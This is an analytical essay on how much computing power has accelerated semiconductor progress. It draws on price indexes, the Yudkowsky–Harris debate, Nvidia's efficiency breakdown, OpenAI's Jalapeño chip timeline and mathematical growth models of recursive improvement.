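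Intel's published cost history is hard to use because it changed between 2012 and 2015. In 2012 the company showed investors a chart with the cost of a transistor falling by about 30% a year around 2000 and about 18% a year after 2007. A 2015 chart covers much of the same period but shows the cost falling by only 12% to 18% a year from 2001 to 2012, and faster after that. Flamm thinks that Intel had stopped counting the transistors on real chips and started using a theoretical density, which ignores the extra space that complicated wiring needs. Intel had also expected its next generation in 2017, with the cost falling by 21% a year. Flamm found that the two-year delay alone, with the same cost per transistor, reduces the fall to 9.7% a year.

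Some of the disagreement may reflect how many chips each company sells. A set of masks cost $450,000 to $700,000 in 2001 and an estimated $10 million to $18 million for the 14-nanometre generation. Intel could spread that cost over hundreds of millions of processors, which a smaller firm could not do.

Memory chip prices provide a comparison from outside Intel. The price of the most common type of memory fell by about 45% a year from 1974 to 1985, by 17% to 25% a year in the following decade, and by 46% a year in the late 1990s, according to the indexes in Flamm's chapter. The Korean price indexes for it were nearly flat from 2011 to 2016. Flamm attributes the slower decline in the decade after 1985 to trade disputes, so even a ten-year change in how fast prices fall need not have a technical cause.

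### Speed and computing per dollar

Until about 2004, each generation of smaller transistors also made processors faster. Once clock speeds stopped rising, gains came largely from putting several processors on each chip, which helps only when programmers can split a program's work between them. Flamm measured processor performance with the SPEC benchmarks, sets of standard programs that engineers time on each processor. On tests that run many copies of a program at once, which suit chips with several processors best, Intel's desktop processors improved by about 25% a year after 2005, compared with more than 60% a year in the late 1990s. The slowdown was greater on tests that run one program at a time, as the last three rows of the table show.

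The price of computing is harder to measure because a $1,000 computer from 1999 is a different product from a $1,000 computer from 1994. Economists often use a hedonic index. They use the prices of many computers to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or speed, and then calculate how the price of a fixed set of features changes. Tuomi collected the price estimates in the table, and Flamm measured the speeds.

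| Period | Measure | Change per year | Time to halve or double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1972 | Price of mainframe computers | −27% | 2.2 years |
| 1972–1984 | Price of computer processors | −19% | 3.3 years |
| 1976–1989 | Price of desktop computers | −18% | 3.5 years |
| 1989–1994 | Price of desktop computers | −34% | 1.7 years |
| 1994–1999 | Price of desktop computers | −41% | 1.3 years |
| 1995–2000 | Speed of Intel desktop processors | +58% | 1.5 years |
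| 2000–2004 | Speed of Intel desktop processors | +33% | 2.4 years |
| 2005–2016 | Speed of Intel desktop processors | +17% | 4.4 years |

Computing got cheaper by 27% a year when engineers did most of the design work by hand, and by less than 20% a year in the first decade or so of simulators and layout programs. If design software had set the pace, prices should have fallen faster from the 1970s on than in the 1950s and 1960s. The comparison is rough, because the studies cover different machines and the early period includes the change from vacuum tubes to transistors, but it does not support the idea that computing power grew faster once computers helped to design chips.

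The rapid price falls reported for the late 1990s are uncertain, because the estimates depend heavily on how economists handle new features. Tuomi also cites an estimate by the economist Ariel Pakes that PC prices fell by only 17% a year from 1995 to 2000.

The same problem affects the later slowdown. According to official US statistics, microprocessor prices fell by about half every year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 3% a year from 2011 to 2015. The economist Stephen Oliner said in *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* that this "didn't make sense" in an industry that still seemed technologically dynamic. He, David Byrne and Daniel Sichel argued that the official method misses improvements because it tracks each model's price separately. If Intel launches a faster chip at the same price as the old one and doesn't cut the old one's price, the index doesn't change, even though buyers get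 more for their money.

Flamm's own hedonic index should reflect such improvements, yet its rate of decline slowed even more than the official index's, from 72% a year in 1998–2001 to 3.5% a year in 2010–2014. He suspects that studies which find no slowdown adjust for speed but leave out other features that make a chip more expensive to produce. In a market he simulated, the true price fall was $10, but a calculation that used speed alone put it at $75.

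Flamm's argument is the stronger one for desktop processors, because benchmark scores, which don't depend on prices, also began to improve more slowly. But his price figures can't show how much of the change was technical. Manufacturing may have improved more slowly, Intel may have passed on less of its savings to customers, or both. The figures also leave out graphics processors, which do thousands of simple calculations at once and have supplied much of the computing power for AI.

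### Is the long-run curve steeper than an exponential?

Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time fell from three years to two to one is about calculations per second for $1,000. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to one of his books, he fitted a smooth curve to this measure for the twentieth century. The curve implies a doubling time of about 4 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000, and it keeps getting steeper. He calls it a double exponential because the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

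This curve predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. Nvidia's best consumer graphics card of that year cost about $1,600 and did about 8 × 10^13 calculations per second at ordinary precision, or about 1/200 of the predicted performance per dollar. The low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

Kurzweil's explanation also needs more than computers helping to design computers. In his simplest model, better computers add to the knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge makes computers better. This loop alone produces only exponential growth. To get faster-than-exponential growth, he assumes in one version that people devote exponentially growing resources to computing, and in another that each piece of knowledge contributes a little more as the total grows, which is a network effect.

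Tuomi tested a different claim, the popular one that transistor counts, processing power or computing per dollar double every 18 months. He concluded that none of them did so regularly. He judged the claim about computing per dollar too harshly because he converted some of the yearly rates incorrectly. A price that falls by 41% a year halves in about 16 months, not the 24 months he gives, so computing per dollar for desktop computers doubled somewhat faster in the late 1990s than the popular claim says. His main point still holds, because doubling times changed from one decade to the next, and changed differently for different measures. In the mid-1990s, prices fell fastest while the transistor count of Intel's processors, by his estimate, grew most slowly.

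The most careful statistical test goes back furthest. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, took six measures covering the storage, transmission and processing of information, each with and without cost. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setters, the machines that beat everything before them, and fitted this curve to each series:

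y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks at a constant rate, which at λ = −0.1 is about eight months per decade. In all six cases, λ was negative and statistically significant, so an ordinary exponential did not fit.

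A doubling time that keeps shrinking in this way reaches zero at some date, when performance would be infinite. The researchers point out that this is impossible, so if the formula is right, the trend has to break down before then. The uncertainties were too large for them to give a useful date.

Nagy and colleagues also tried two straight lines joined at a single bend, which fitted about as well as the smooth curve. The smooth curve implies that growth was still speeding up in the age of chips, but with a single bend, growth may have sped up once and then held steady. They mention that the economist William Nordhaus found a major break in computing speed around the Second World War, when electronic computers began to replace mechanical calculators. An acceleration at that point would be real, but computers designing chips could not have caused it, because chips did not yet exist.

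The three disagree mostly because they cover different periods and use different measures. Kurzweil and Nagy's team compare the whole electronic era with the mechanical one before it, and almost any curve that covers both eras gets steeper. Tuomi looked at about three decades of chips and PCs, a period so short that irregularities hide any gradual change. All three also finished before the slowdown was fully visible. Nagy's team used data that other researchers had published in 2006, so rejecting steady growth in their series is little evidence about the years since.

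### Eighteen times the effort

Transistor counts grew steadily, but the research effort behind that growth increased. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The economists calculated the number of "effective" researchers by dividing the industry's research and development spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so the figure includes spending on equipment.

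In their accounting, the growth rate is the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. If the number rose 18-fold and growth stayed the same, productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving about once a decade. A research effort the size of the one in the early 1970s would today double chip density about every 36 years instead of every two. Moore himself noticed the start of this decline. Tuomi quotes him as saying in 1979 that design costs were doubling every two years and overtaking manufacturing costs.

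The fall in productivity is remarkable because the researchers' tools improved so much over the same period. Each doubling became 18 times harder if the computers and software made no difference to a researcher's output, and 180 times harder if they made each researcher ten times as productive. The transistor count follows the same straight line in both cases, so the line shows only that more effort and better tools roughly offset the rising difficulty, not how much each of them rose. This makes premise 2 poor evidence for step 4 of the argument, even for the one quantity of which it is roughly true.

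It is unlikely that they cancelled out for fifty years by chance, because chipmakers had a reason to make it happen. Flamm describes how Moore's prediction became a timetable for the whole industry, first informally and then through the road map. A company that works to a timetable hires as many engineers as it needs to meet the next date, so better tools would mostly let it meet that date with fewer engineers. Tuomi rejects the idea that Moore's law drove the industry in this way, and the irregular growth he found is some evidence for his view. But to the extent that companies did aim for a fixed pace, better tools would have reduced the number of people they had to hire and hardly changed the growth curve.

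## How much does progress in chips depend on the computers that designers use?

The growth record doesn't show how much of the progress in chips came from better computers, because the number of engineers and the amount of money grew at the same time. A thought experiment can change only the computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines Intel's engineers working with computers from a different decade.

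### Computers from 1998 and 2018

Yudkowsky imagined two cases. In one, Intel's engineers of 2008 may use only the kinds of computer available in 1998. In the other, they receive computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so they gain the computing power but can't learn from how the machines work inside. Yudkowsky took 18 months as the normal doubling time and guessed that it would be about 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones. He thought it would be badly wrong to expect a tenfold speedup, with a doubling every 1.8 months until Intel caught up with the sealed machines.

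The idea behind the test comes from personal finance. Suppose someone unexpectedly receives $10,000. The money will raise their income in later years if they always invest half of any windfall, but not if they buy $100 of bonds a year whatever happens. The effect of a sudden gift therefore shows how much of a process's output is reinvested in its growth. If Intel's engineers were programs running on Intel's chips, faster chips would speed them up by the same factor, but Yudkowsky expected engineers who only use computers to gain very little.

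The compute exponent, β, puts guesses like these on one scale. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to C^β, where C is the computing power available to the developers. If β is 1, doubling their computing power doubles the pace, and if β is 0, it makes no difference. Ten years of doubling every 18 months multiplies C by about 100. If that increase shortens the doubling time from 18 months to 17, the pace rises by 6% and β is about 0.012, because 100^0.012 is about 1.06. The tenfold speedup that Yudkowsky ruled out would need a β of 0.5.

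Yudkowsky believed that a lack of computing power was not holding Intel's engineers back, and he guessed that Intel spent little on computing compared with salaries and factories. He had never worked at Intel, and he invited anyone who had to correct him. When a commenter objected that no computer from 1998 could simulate the newest research chips, he answered that Intel would link many old machines together and still spend an insignificant part of its income on them. However, he thought that simulating the physics of a new chip technology might be too much for the old machines.

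### A reply from a former Intel engineer

Jed Harris, who had spent two years in process engineering at Intel, running its AI lab, answered in the comments that more computing power leads to faster progress. He wrote that the relationship is probably close to linear, which would put β near 1.

His main example was timing. A chip's clock can tick no faster than a signal can get through the slowest chain of gates, which engineers call the critical path. They simulate the circuit to find this path, change it, and simulate again to see whether the change worked. If the simulation is crude, they have to leave a safety margin and run the chip more slowly than it could go. A more realistic simulation lets them cut the margin, but computing power usually limits how realistic it can be. Engineers still have to do this work when they move an old design to a smaller process, because the physics changes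 with size and a different path may become the slowest.

In another example, from the factory, a colleague of Harris's worked out how to watch electric charges move through a running chip with a scanning electron microscope. He wrote much of the control software in Lisp and used the tool to find the cause of serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose. Harris argued that engineers make progress by trying out new tools, and that fast computers let them use software that runs inefficiently but is easy to change. On this account, computing power partly substitutes for the engineer's time.

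Yudkowsky pressed Harris for a number. Harris found it easier to imagine a company whose computers were always ten years ahead. He estimated that with the same designers and the same tolerance for errors, it would complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. His evidence was that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. This evidence is weak, because cycles would also have stayed the same length if Intel had fixed its schedule and hired as many people as it needed, which it did to some extent.

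Harris was much more cautious about process technology. He had not designed processes himself, but he knew that the work required many physical experiments, most of which a better computer would not speed up. He therefore assumed that computing power had no effect on process technology. With far faster computers, Intel would then have had design cycles hundreds of times shorter but no more transistors to design with. Redesigning the same chip hundreds of times makes little business sense, so he expected the company to try stranger designs, such as chips without a central clock or circuits that compute with probabilities. He saw room for improvement because only about a tenth of the devices on a chip changed state at any clock tick. With far weaker computers, Intel would have left wide timing margins, brought out new designs much more slowly, and moved sooner to chips with several processors.

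The two men disagree less than they seem to. Harris's assumption makes β zero for the number of transistors, which is what Moore's law strictly describes, and this is even lower than Yudkowsky's guess. They disagree about how much faster and better chips could become with the same number of transistors. Harris allowed that the whole curve would be steeper if process development also sped up in proportion to computing power, but he called this a very big "if".

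### Could Intel have bought more computing power?

Harris had argued that Intel could not replace one fast processor with many slow ones, because few programmers could write simulations that split well across them. But by 2008 clock speeds had been flat for several years, and Yudkowsky asked whether Moore's law should therefore slow down. Harris thought it mostly would not, because programmers had learned to get nearly proportional speedups from dozens of processors, and often from hundreds, so Intel could keep most of its gains for perhaps another ten years. He expected trouble only with new kinds of simulation that break the existing software's assumptions.

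Another commenter found this too convenient, because parallel software would have had to improve at just the right rate to keep Moore's law on pace. If the speed of a single processor was the limit, progress should have slowed when that speed stopped rising. If parallel software removed the limit, Intel could have spent more money and pulled ahead of Moore's law.

A critic developed this objection in an online discussion in 2012. He argued that transistor counts had kept rising after clock speeds stopped rising, so the speed of a single processor was not holding back progress, and that a company short of parallel computing could have bought more. One of Harris's defenders replied that there was no coincidence to explain, because Moore's law is a business plan that the industry shares, and companies sped up their simulations just enough to stay on schedule. The defender added that if an engineer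 spends, say, 30% of the time waiting for simulations, that limits how much it is worth paying to shorten the wait, and in a year or two the same money will buy machines twice as fast. The critic answered, correctly, that this gives up the claim that computing was a bottleneck, since a company that buys as much computing as its schedule requires does not have a shortage.

The 30% figure is only an example, but it suggests something both sides missed, which is that slower computers would delay chip design much more than faster ones would speed it up. Take a ten-month project in which engineers spend three months waiting for computers. With computers a hundred times faster, the project takes just over seven months, so it goes 1.4 times as fast. With computers a hundred times slower, it takes 307 months, or more than 25 years. The average β is about 0.08 for the improvement and 0.74 for the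 deterioration. In practice, the engineers wouldn't wait 25 years. They would simulate less and settle for a safer, slower chip, as Harris described. Even so, there is no reason to expect the symmetrical answers of 17 and 19 months. The asymmetry also helps explain how people can say both that computers do a huge part of the work in chip design and that more of them would hardly matter.

If Intel could buy as much computing as it wanted, its budget gives a rough idea of how much a little more would have raised output. A company that keeps its costs down buys an input until another dollar spent on it adds no more output than a dollar spent elsewhere. If computing takes 2% of the budget, 1% more computing should raise output by roughly 0.02%, a β of 0.02.

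Intel spent nearly $6 billion on research and development in 2008 and more than $5 billion on factories and equipment. If it owned, say, 100,000 servers for design work, paid $5,000 for each, and replaced them every four years, they would have cost $125 million a year, about 2% of the research budget and 1% of the two budgets together. Electricity and staff would add to this, but the result is close to Yudkowsky's guess. EDA software was a bigger expense for the industry. Its three largest sellers, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, together took in about $3 billion in 2008, a little over half of what Intel alone spent on research. But most of that money paid for programmers' work, so it is a poor measure of the value of faster computers.

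People's time is still a large cost in chip design. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a lecture in Singapore, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally estimated that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that labor costs $900 million before the company manufactures any chips.

However, budgets are a poor guide to large changes and to things that money cannot buy, such as a 2018 processor in 2008. This matters most for work that computers have to do in sequence. Engineers can run thousands of separate short tests on thousands of servers at once, so a larger budget helps almost as much as a faster processor would. But starting an operating system on an unfinished chip is one long sequence of steps, each dependent on the one before. Adding servers helps much less with that, which is one reason companies buy emulators.

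Verification takes up about half of a typical project, which also limits the possible gain. Part of that time goes to writing tests and tracing errors, which people do. Even if faster computers eliminated verification entirely, the design would still take about half as long as it does now. Harris's speedup by a factor of hundreds would require computers to take over nearly all the other work as well.

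### The pace of the factory

*Intelligent Computing* (2022), a survey of computing research, estimates that a transistor prototype typically takes around ten years to get from the laboratory to general manufacturing. Companies work on several generations at once, so a new one can arrive every two or three years.

Chip factories take years to build even when the manufacturing process already works. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, using a process it had already run in Taiwan. Faster computers do little to speed up construction or the delivery of machinery.

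Once the factory is running, a wafer on an advanced process goes through more than a thousand steps, which take about three months or more. Process engineers can test a few steps separately, but they have to wait for the wafer to be finished to see how a change affects a complete chip. A team that needs eight full consecutive rounds of trial and correction therefore needs at least two years.

Better simulation of transistors and masks can reduce the number of rounds. One commenter in 2008 argued that better simulation had made the steps from 65 to 45 and then to 32 nanometres possible. Another thought the real difficulty was getting circuits of the new size to work reliably. Both can be true, since simulation narrows down what to try, but only the factory can confirm that it works. Harris's figure of zero is therefore probably too low for process technology, and Yudkowsky's exception for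 physics was sensible.

Intel's record suggests that the true value isn't close to 1. The generation after its 14-nanometre process took five years to reach volume production, although Intel had far more computing power by then than when it kept to a two-year schedule. If progress had been proportional to computing power, successive generations should have taken less time, unless their difficulty grew faster than computers improved. This evidence comes from a single company, and TSMC and Samsung did not have the same delay.

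### How much of the recent gain came from design?

Chip design responds to computing power more readily than process technology does, so it matters how much of the improvement in chips comes from each. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, written for Nvidia, Merritt contrasts the present with a generation ago, when engineers essentially relied on ever smaller and faster transistors. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) broke down a thousandfold increase in how fast a single Nvidia chip performs inference, which means running a finished neural network. The Singapore lecture extends the comparison to 12 years and a 5,000-fold increase.

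| Source of the gain | Ten years (2023 talk) | Twelve years (2026 lecture) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | about 13× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| Process technology | 2.5× | 3× |
| Two pieces of silicon in one package | – | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

The figure of 13 is what the other factors leave over, since the lecture states no separate one.

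Using shorter numbers helped most. In 2012 Nvidia's chips calculated with 32-bit numbers, and the newest ones can use 4 bits. Multiplying two numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving their length cuts the energy needed to about a quarter. Neural networks still work adequately with less precision if engineers choose the range of the numbers carefully.

Complex instructions reduced overhead. Before a processor can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. By Dally's figures, this overhead uses about 30 picojoules of energy, 20 times as much as a single multiplication and addition. Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, which takes 128 arithmetic operations, so the chip incurs the overhead once instead of many times. Overhead then makes up about a fifth of the energy. The third gain comes from networks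 in which engineers have set two of every four weights to zero, which lets the chip skip half of the multiplications.

Process technology accounts for a factor of only 3 in the 5,000-fold improvement. Dally says that wire spacing shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. He would have expected about 7 from the names of the generations, which went from 28 nanometres to 4, but he calls those names "a little bit made up".

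These figures understate the contribution of process technology. Dally estimated it from performance per watt, which leaves out the benefit of fitting more transistors on a chip. The K20X, the chip at the start of his chart, had about 7 billion transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion. Nvidia used the extra transistors to build its matrix units. He also compares 32-bit operations on the old chip with 8-bit or 4-bit operations on the new one, and counts skipped operations on zeros as work done. The improvement was far smaller for scientists who need high-precision numbers.

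Research on specialised chips gives more reason to doubt that design can keep improving without growth in the number of transistors. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) summarises work by Fuchs and Wentzlaff, who concluded that much of the benefit of specialisation comes from making better use of a given number of transistors. A chip with 100 billion transistors cannot switch them all on at once without overheating. If the number of usable transistors stops growing, designers have fewer new arrangements to try, and the returns from specialisation shrink until the industry reaches a limit that the two researchers call an "accelerator wall".

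Dally's thousandfold gain does not refute this, because much of it came from a one-time change. Nvidia designed the 2012 chip for graphics and scientific computing, then adapted its successors to neural networks. That conversion is now well advanced. Overhead is down to about 11% of the energy used in Nvidia's current GPUs, so removing the rest would save little. Numbers have shrunk from 32 bits to 4, and two more halvings would bring them to a single bit. Dally still sees room for several doublings, partly through clever coding, but he said the next steps would be harder. He also expects less from each new manufacturing process than from changes in design.

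The breakdown separates design from process technology, but it doesn't show how much of the progress in design came from designers' computers and how much from their ideas. The history of skipping zeros is more informative on that question. Dally and a colleague showed in 2015 that most of the connections in a neural network could be removed without loss of accuracy. He then spent four or five years looking for a way to exploit this in hardware, and published several designs that he now calls bad ideas. One of them multiplied all the non-zero numbers together and sorted out the results afterwards, which required an inefficient extra step to add them into memory. The solution was to force the zeros into a regular pattern. Faster simulation might have exposed the flaws in the earlier designs sooner, but the main reason for the delay was that nobody had yet thought of using a regular pattern.

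Computing power helped more directly in MAGNet, a system that generates chip designs from an adjustable description. Nvidia's researchers used it to compare many ways of dividing up the calculation and moving data around the chip. Harris's account fits well here, because quick experiments let the designers explore more possibilities.

### If design took no time at all

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how much time a perfect designer could save. OpenAI developed the inference chip with Broadcom and reports that it took nine months from initial design to tape-out, with help from the company's own AI models (OpenAI, 2026). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months, starting from the first hiring for the team in mid-2024. Both figures are shorter than the 18 to 24 months that Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* gives as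 typical for an advanced chip.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip reached tape-out in November 2025. By late August 2026 the team had spent three months testing finished chips, so the first ones must have arrived around the end of May, after six months of making the masks, processing the wafers and packaging the chips with their memory. In August a revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was in the factory. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that production qualification was still under way that month and that the company planned to begin using the chip by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) adds that OpenAI expects real volume in 2027. According to Shan and colleagues, production will rise gradually over that year, with most of the output at its end.

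The end of 2027 is 25 months after tape-out. The table shows what would happen if design took no time and everything after tape-out stayed the same.

| Time spent on design | Start of design to high volume | With instant design | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months (OpenAI's count) | 34 months | 25 months | 26% |
| 16 months (from first hiring) | 41 months | 25 months | 39% |
| 24 months (slow end of typical) | 49 months | 25 months | 49% |

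By OpenAI's count, if the design had started on the same day and taken no time at all, high-volume production would move from the end of 2027 to about the end of March 2027. Even if the design would otherwise take 24 months, doing it instantly would make the whole project only about twice as fast.

The factory does not account for all of the 25 months, however. A designer who made no mistakes would not need a revised version, and better software could shorten testing. The chip was also OpenAI's first, so part of the delay may come from arranging production and data centres. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia, which has long experience, finished the tape-out of its Rubin processor in October 2025 and was starting to ship systems to customers by August 2026. If the steps after tape-out take ten months, eliminating a 24-month design phase would cut the total from 34 months to 10, a more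 than threefold speedup. This is the most favourable case, because first shipments come well before high-volume production.

Shortening each project also does not necessarily speed up progress from one chip to the next. In August 2026, with Jalapeño still in qualification, OpenAI described its second generation as deep in development and its third as taking shape. When projects overlap like this, instant design could bring every chip forward by nine months and leave the interval between them unchanged. Progress would jump ahead once, then continue at the same rate. The interval would shrink only if each design had to wait for lessons from the previous one, or if a shortage of designers kept the company from starting more designs.

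If OpenAI had finished designing Jalapeño nine months earlier, the chip might also have been different. Its main processor uses the same TSMC process as Rubin's, and finishing the design sooner would not have made a finer process available. Jalapeño was also among the first chips to use HBM4, a new generation of fast memory. OpenAI might have had to wait for that memory or design the chip around an older, slower kind.

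## What should this feedback do to a growth curve?

Guesses at the compute exponent β range from about 0.01, for Intel as Yudkowsky imagined it, to nearly 1, for chip design as Harris remembered it. Predicting a growth curve also requires knowing how quickly the next improvement becomes harder to find. The roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky each wrote a small mathematical model of computers helping to improve computers. Some of their equations give exponential growth, while others give infinite computing power on a definite date. A little algebra shows which assumptions cause the difference.

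### People alone, computers alone, or both

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, uses two quantities, the world's knowledge W and the speed of its computers V. He assumes that every fixed addition to knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor:

V = exp(W)

Here exp(W) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power W. Moravec was thinking of independent inventions that multiply one another's effects. A better sorting method might halve the work, a new processor design might get twice the computation out of the same gates, and a new type of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would make a computer eight times as powerful.

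He then tried three assumptions about who produces the knowledge. In each equation, dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and he chose the units so that no other constants appear.

1. **People alone.** A constant number of people work at a steady pace, so dW/dt = 1. Knowledge grows in a straight line, W = t, and speed grows as V = exp(t). This is Moore's law with no feedback at all.
2. **Computers alone.** Knowledge grows in proportion to computer speed, so dW/dt = V = exp(W). The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and counts up towards zero. Speed is 1/4 at t = −4, 1/2 at t = −2, 1 at t = −1 and 2 at t = −1/2. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite at t = 0.
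3. **Both together.** The two contributions add up, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), which is almost exactly exp(t) at first and also becomes infinite at t = 0.

Moravec thought the third case the most realistic, but he called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger store of it may take more computing. He tried weaker links between knowledge and speed, and was surprised at how hard it was to remove the infinity. It still occurs if V = exp(√W), and even if V = W². Growth is exponential when speed is merely proportional to knowledge.

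### Feedback as the cause of the exponential

Kurzweil's model starts from that last case. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, published a first version, and the cleaner one in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* has two equations:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow by a constant percentage a year. If a fixed group of people produced the knowledge instead, both would grow linearly. Kurzweil's exponential therefore depends on help from computers, whereas in Moravec's model people can produce one on their own.

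Kurzweil gets his faster curve by adding exponentially growing resources, N = c₃·exp(c₄t). Knowledge then grows at the rate c₂NV, so its percentage growth rate is c₁c₂c₃·exp(c₄t), which makes the curve a double exponential. If spending on computing doubled every ten years, the doubling time of computing power would halve every ten years.

Kurzweil's alternative version, which includes the network effect, is dW/dt = W + W·ln W, and it also produces a double exponential. He knew that a slightly stronger equation, such as dW/dt = W², reaches infinity in a finite time. He rejected such equations because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he thought the historical data matched a double exponential.

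### Researchers who run on their own chips

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky began with ordinary Moore's law, s = exp(t), where s is computer speed. He then asked whether t should measure calendar time or the time researchers have spent thinking and experimenting. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so the two have advanced at the same rate and the historical record fits both.

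They come apart if the researchers are programs running on the chips they design. Let y be the researchers' accumulated thinking time. They think at the speed of their computers, so

dy/dt = s = exp(y)

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), and computer speed is s = 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite at time C. This is Moravec's computers-only case with y in place of W. Chips from six doublings ahead would make these researchers work 64 times as fast in calendar time. For human engineers, Yudkowsky guesses a β of 0.012, at which the same chips would speed up progress by about 5%.

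Yudkowsky did not think the scenario was realistic. He had to assume that robots, factories and the rest of the economy sped up along with the researchers. Hanson objected that the model was extremely stark and left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

The method also works with less favourable research curves. Yudkowsky imagined that chips would stop improving for ten years of research time around 2020. With a doubling every 18 months from 2008, the researchers would by then run 256 times as fast as before, so the standstill would last two weeks. If the curve flattened permanently, running the researchers on their own chips would not make chips improve again.

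### One equation for the three models

A single equation can hold all of these cases apart from Moravec's sum of people and computers:

g = k·H^(1−β)·S^(β−θ)

S is computing power, and g is its annual percentage growth rate. H is human research effort, and k is a constant that covers everything else, such as how good the methods are. The compute exponent β sets how much computers help. The difficulty exponent θ sets how much each gain slows the next one. With a θ of 0.2, for example, each doubling of computing power makes the next one 13% slower if nothing else changes. The equation assumes that the designers' own computers improve as fast as the chips they design.

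The relationship between knowledge (W) and speed (V) determines θ. If V = W^m, then θ = 1/m. Kurzweil's V = c₁W has m = 1, so θ is 1. Moravec's V = W² gives a θ of 1/2, and his V = exp(W), which eventually outgrows every power of W, corresponds to a θ of 0.

| Model, with constant human effort | β | θ | Growth of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, people alone | 0 | 0 | Exponential |
| Moravec, computers alone, V = exp(W) | 1 | 0 | Infinite at a finite time |
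| Yudkowsky, researchers on their own chips | 1 | 0 | Infinite at a finite time |
| Moravec, computers alone, V = W² | 1 | 1/2 | Infinite at a finite time |
| Kurzweil, basic model | 1 | 1 | Exponential |
| Kurzweil, with growing resources | 1 | 1 (and k grows) | Double exponential |

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky agree about the feedback but disagree about how quickly progress gets harder. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil why his chart showed the same trend continuing after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil's impromptu answer seemed to be that Moore's law might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at solving problems. That would mean β = θ in the equation, but Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two to match.

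### When growth settles and when it runs away

Research effort on chips has not stayed constant, so suppose that H grows at a rate n. The growth rate g then changes, in percentage terms, at the rate

(1−β)n + (β−θ)g

The first term is the push from additional people. The second combines the help from better computers with the drag from harder problems.

If θ is larger than β, the second term is negative, and it gets larger as growth speeds up. The two terms cancel when

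g = (1−β)n/(θ−β)

Growth faster than this slows down and slower growth speeds up, so the curve settles into a steady exponential. The constant k does not appear in the formula, so a better method that only raises k makes progress faster for a time but doesn't change the growth rate it eventually settles at. If effort stops growing, n is zero and the growth rate drifts down towards zero.

If β is larger than θ, both terms are positive, and growth accelerates until it reaches infinity at a finite time. With constant effort, this takes 1/((β−θ)g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. For Yudkowsky's researchers and an initial doubling time of 18 months, that is 26 months. The simple sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... gives 36 months because the researchers speed up only after each complete doubling in that calculation.

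On the boundary, where β equals θ, growth is exponential if effort is constant. If effort grows and β is below 1, growth is double exponential.

Economists know the settling case well. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, changed the standard theory of research-driven growth because the long-run record of industrial countries contradicted it. In his version, the long-run growth rate depends only on quantities that economists usually take as given. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, describes the rate as the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. With a β of 0, the formula above becomes n/θ, which has the same form.

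Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the same three regimes to AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The regime depends on how much additional progress follows from a 1% higher level of technology. If it is less than 1%, growth fizzles out unless other inputs keep growing, and if it is more than 1%, growth accelerates. Exactly 1% is the knife-edge case between the two. They put semiconductors well below 1%. Their tentative calculation for AI research is also below 1%, although they think the feedback there is getting stronger.

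### Different feedback, same straight line

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The 18-fold rise in research effort since the early 1970s is growth of roughly 6.7% a year, and a doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of 34.7%. If computers contributed nothing to progress (β = 0), the formula reproduces Moore's law with θ = 0.19. If they did contribute, with β = 0.1, it fits just as well with θ = 0.27.

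Every β below 1 has a matching θ of about 0.19 + 0.81β. Stronger feedback with faster-rising difficulty produces the same straight line as weaker feedback with slower-rising difficulty, so more decades of growth-curve data would not help tell them apart.

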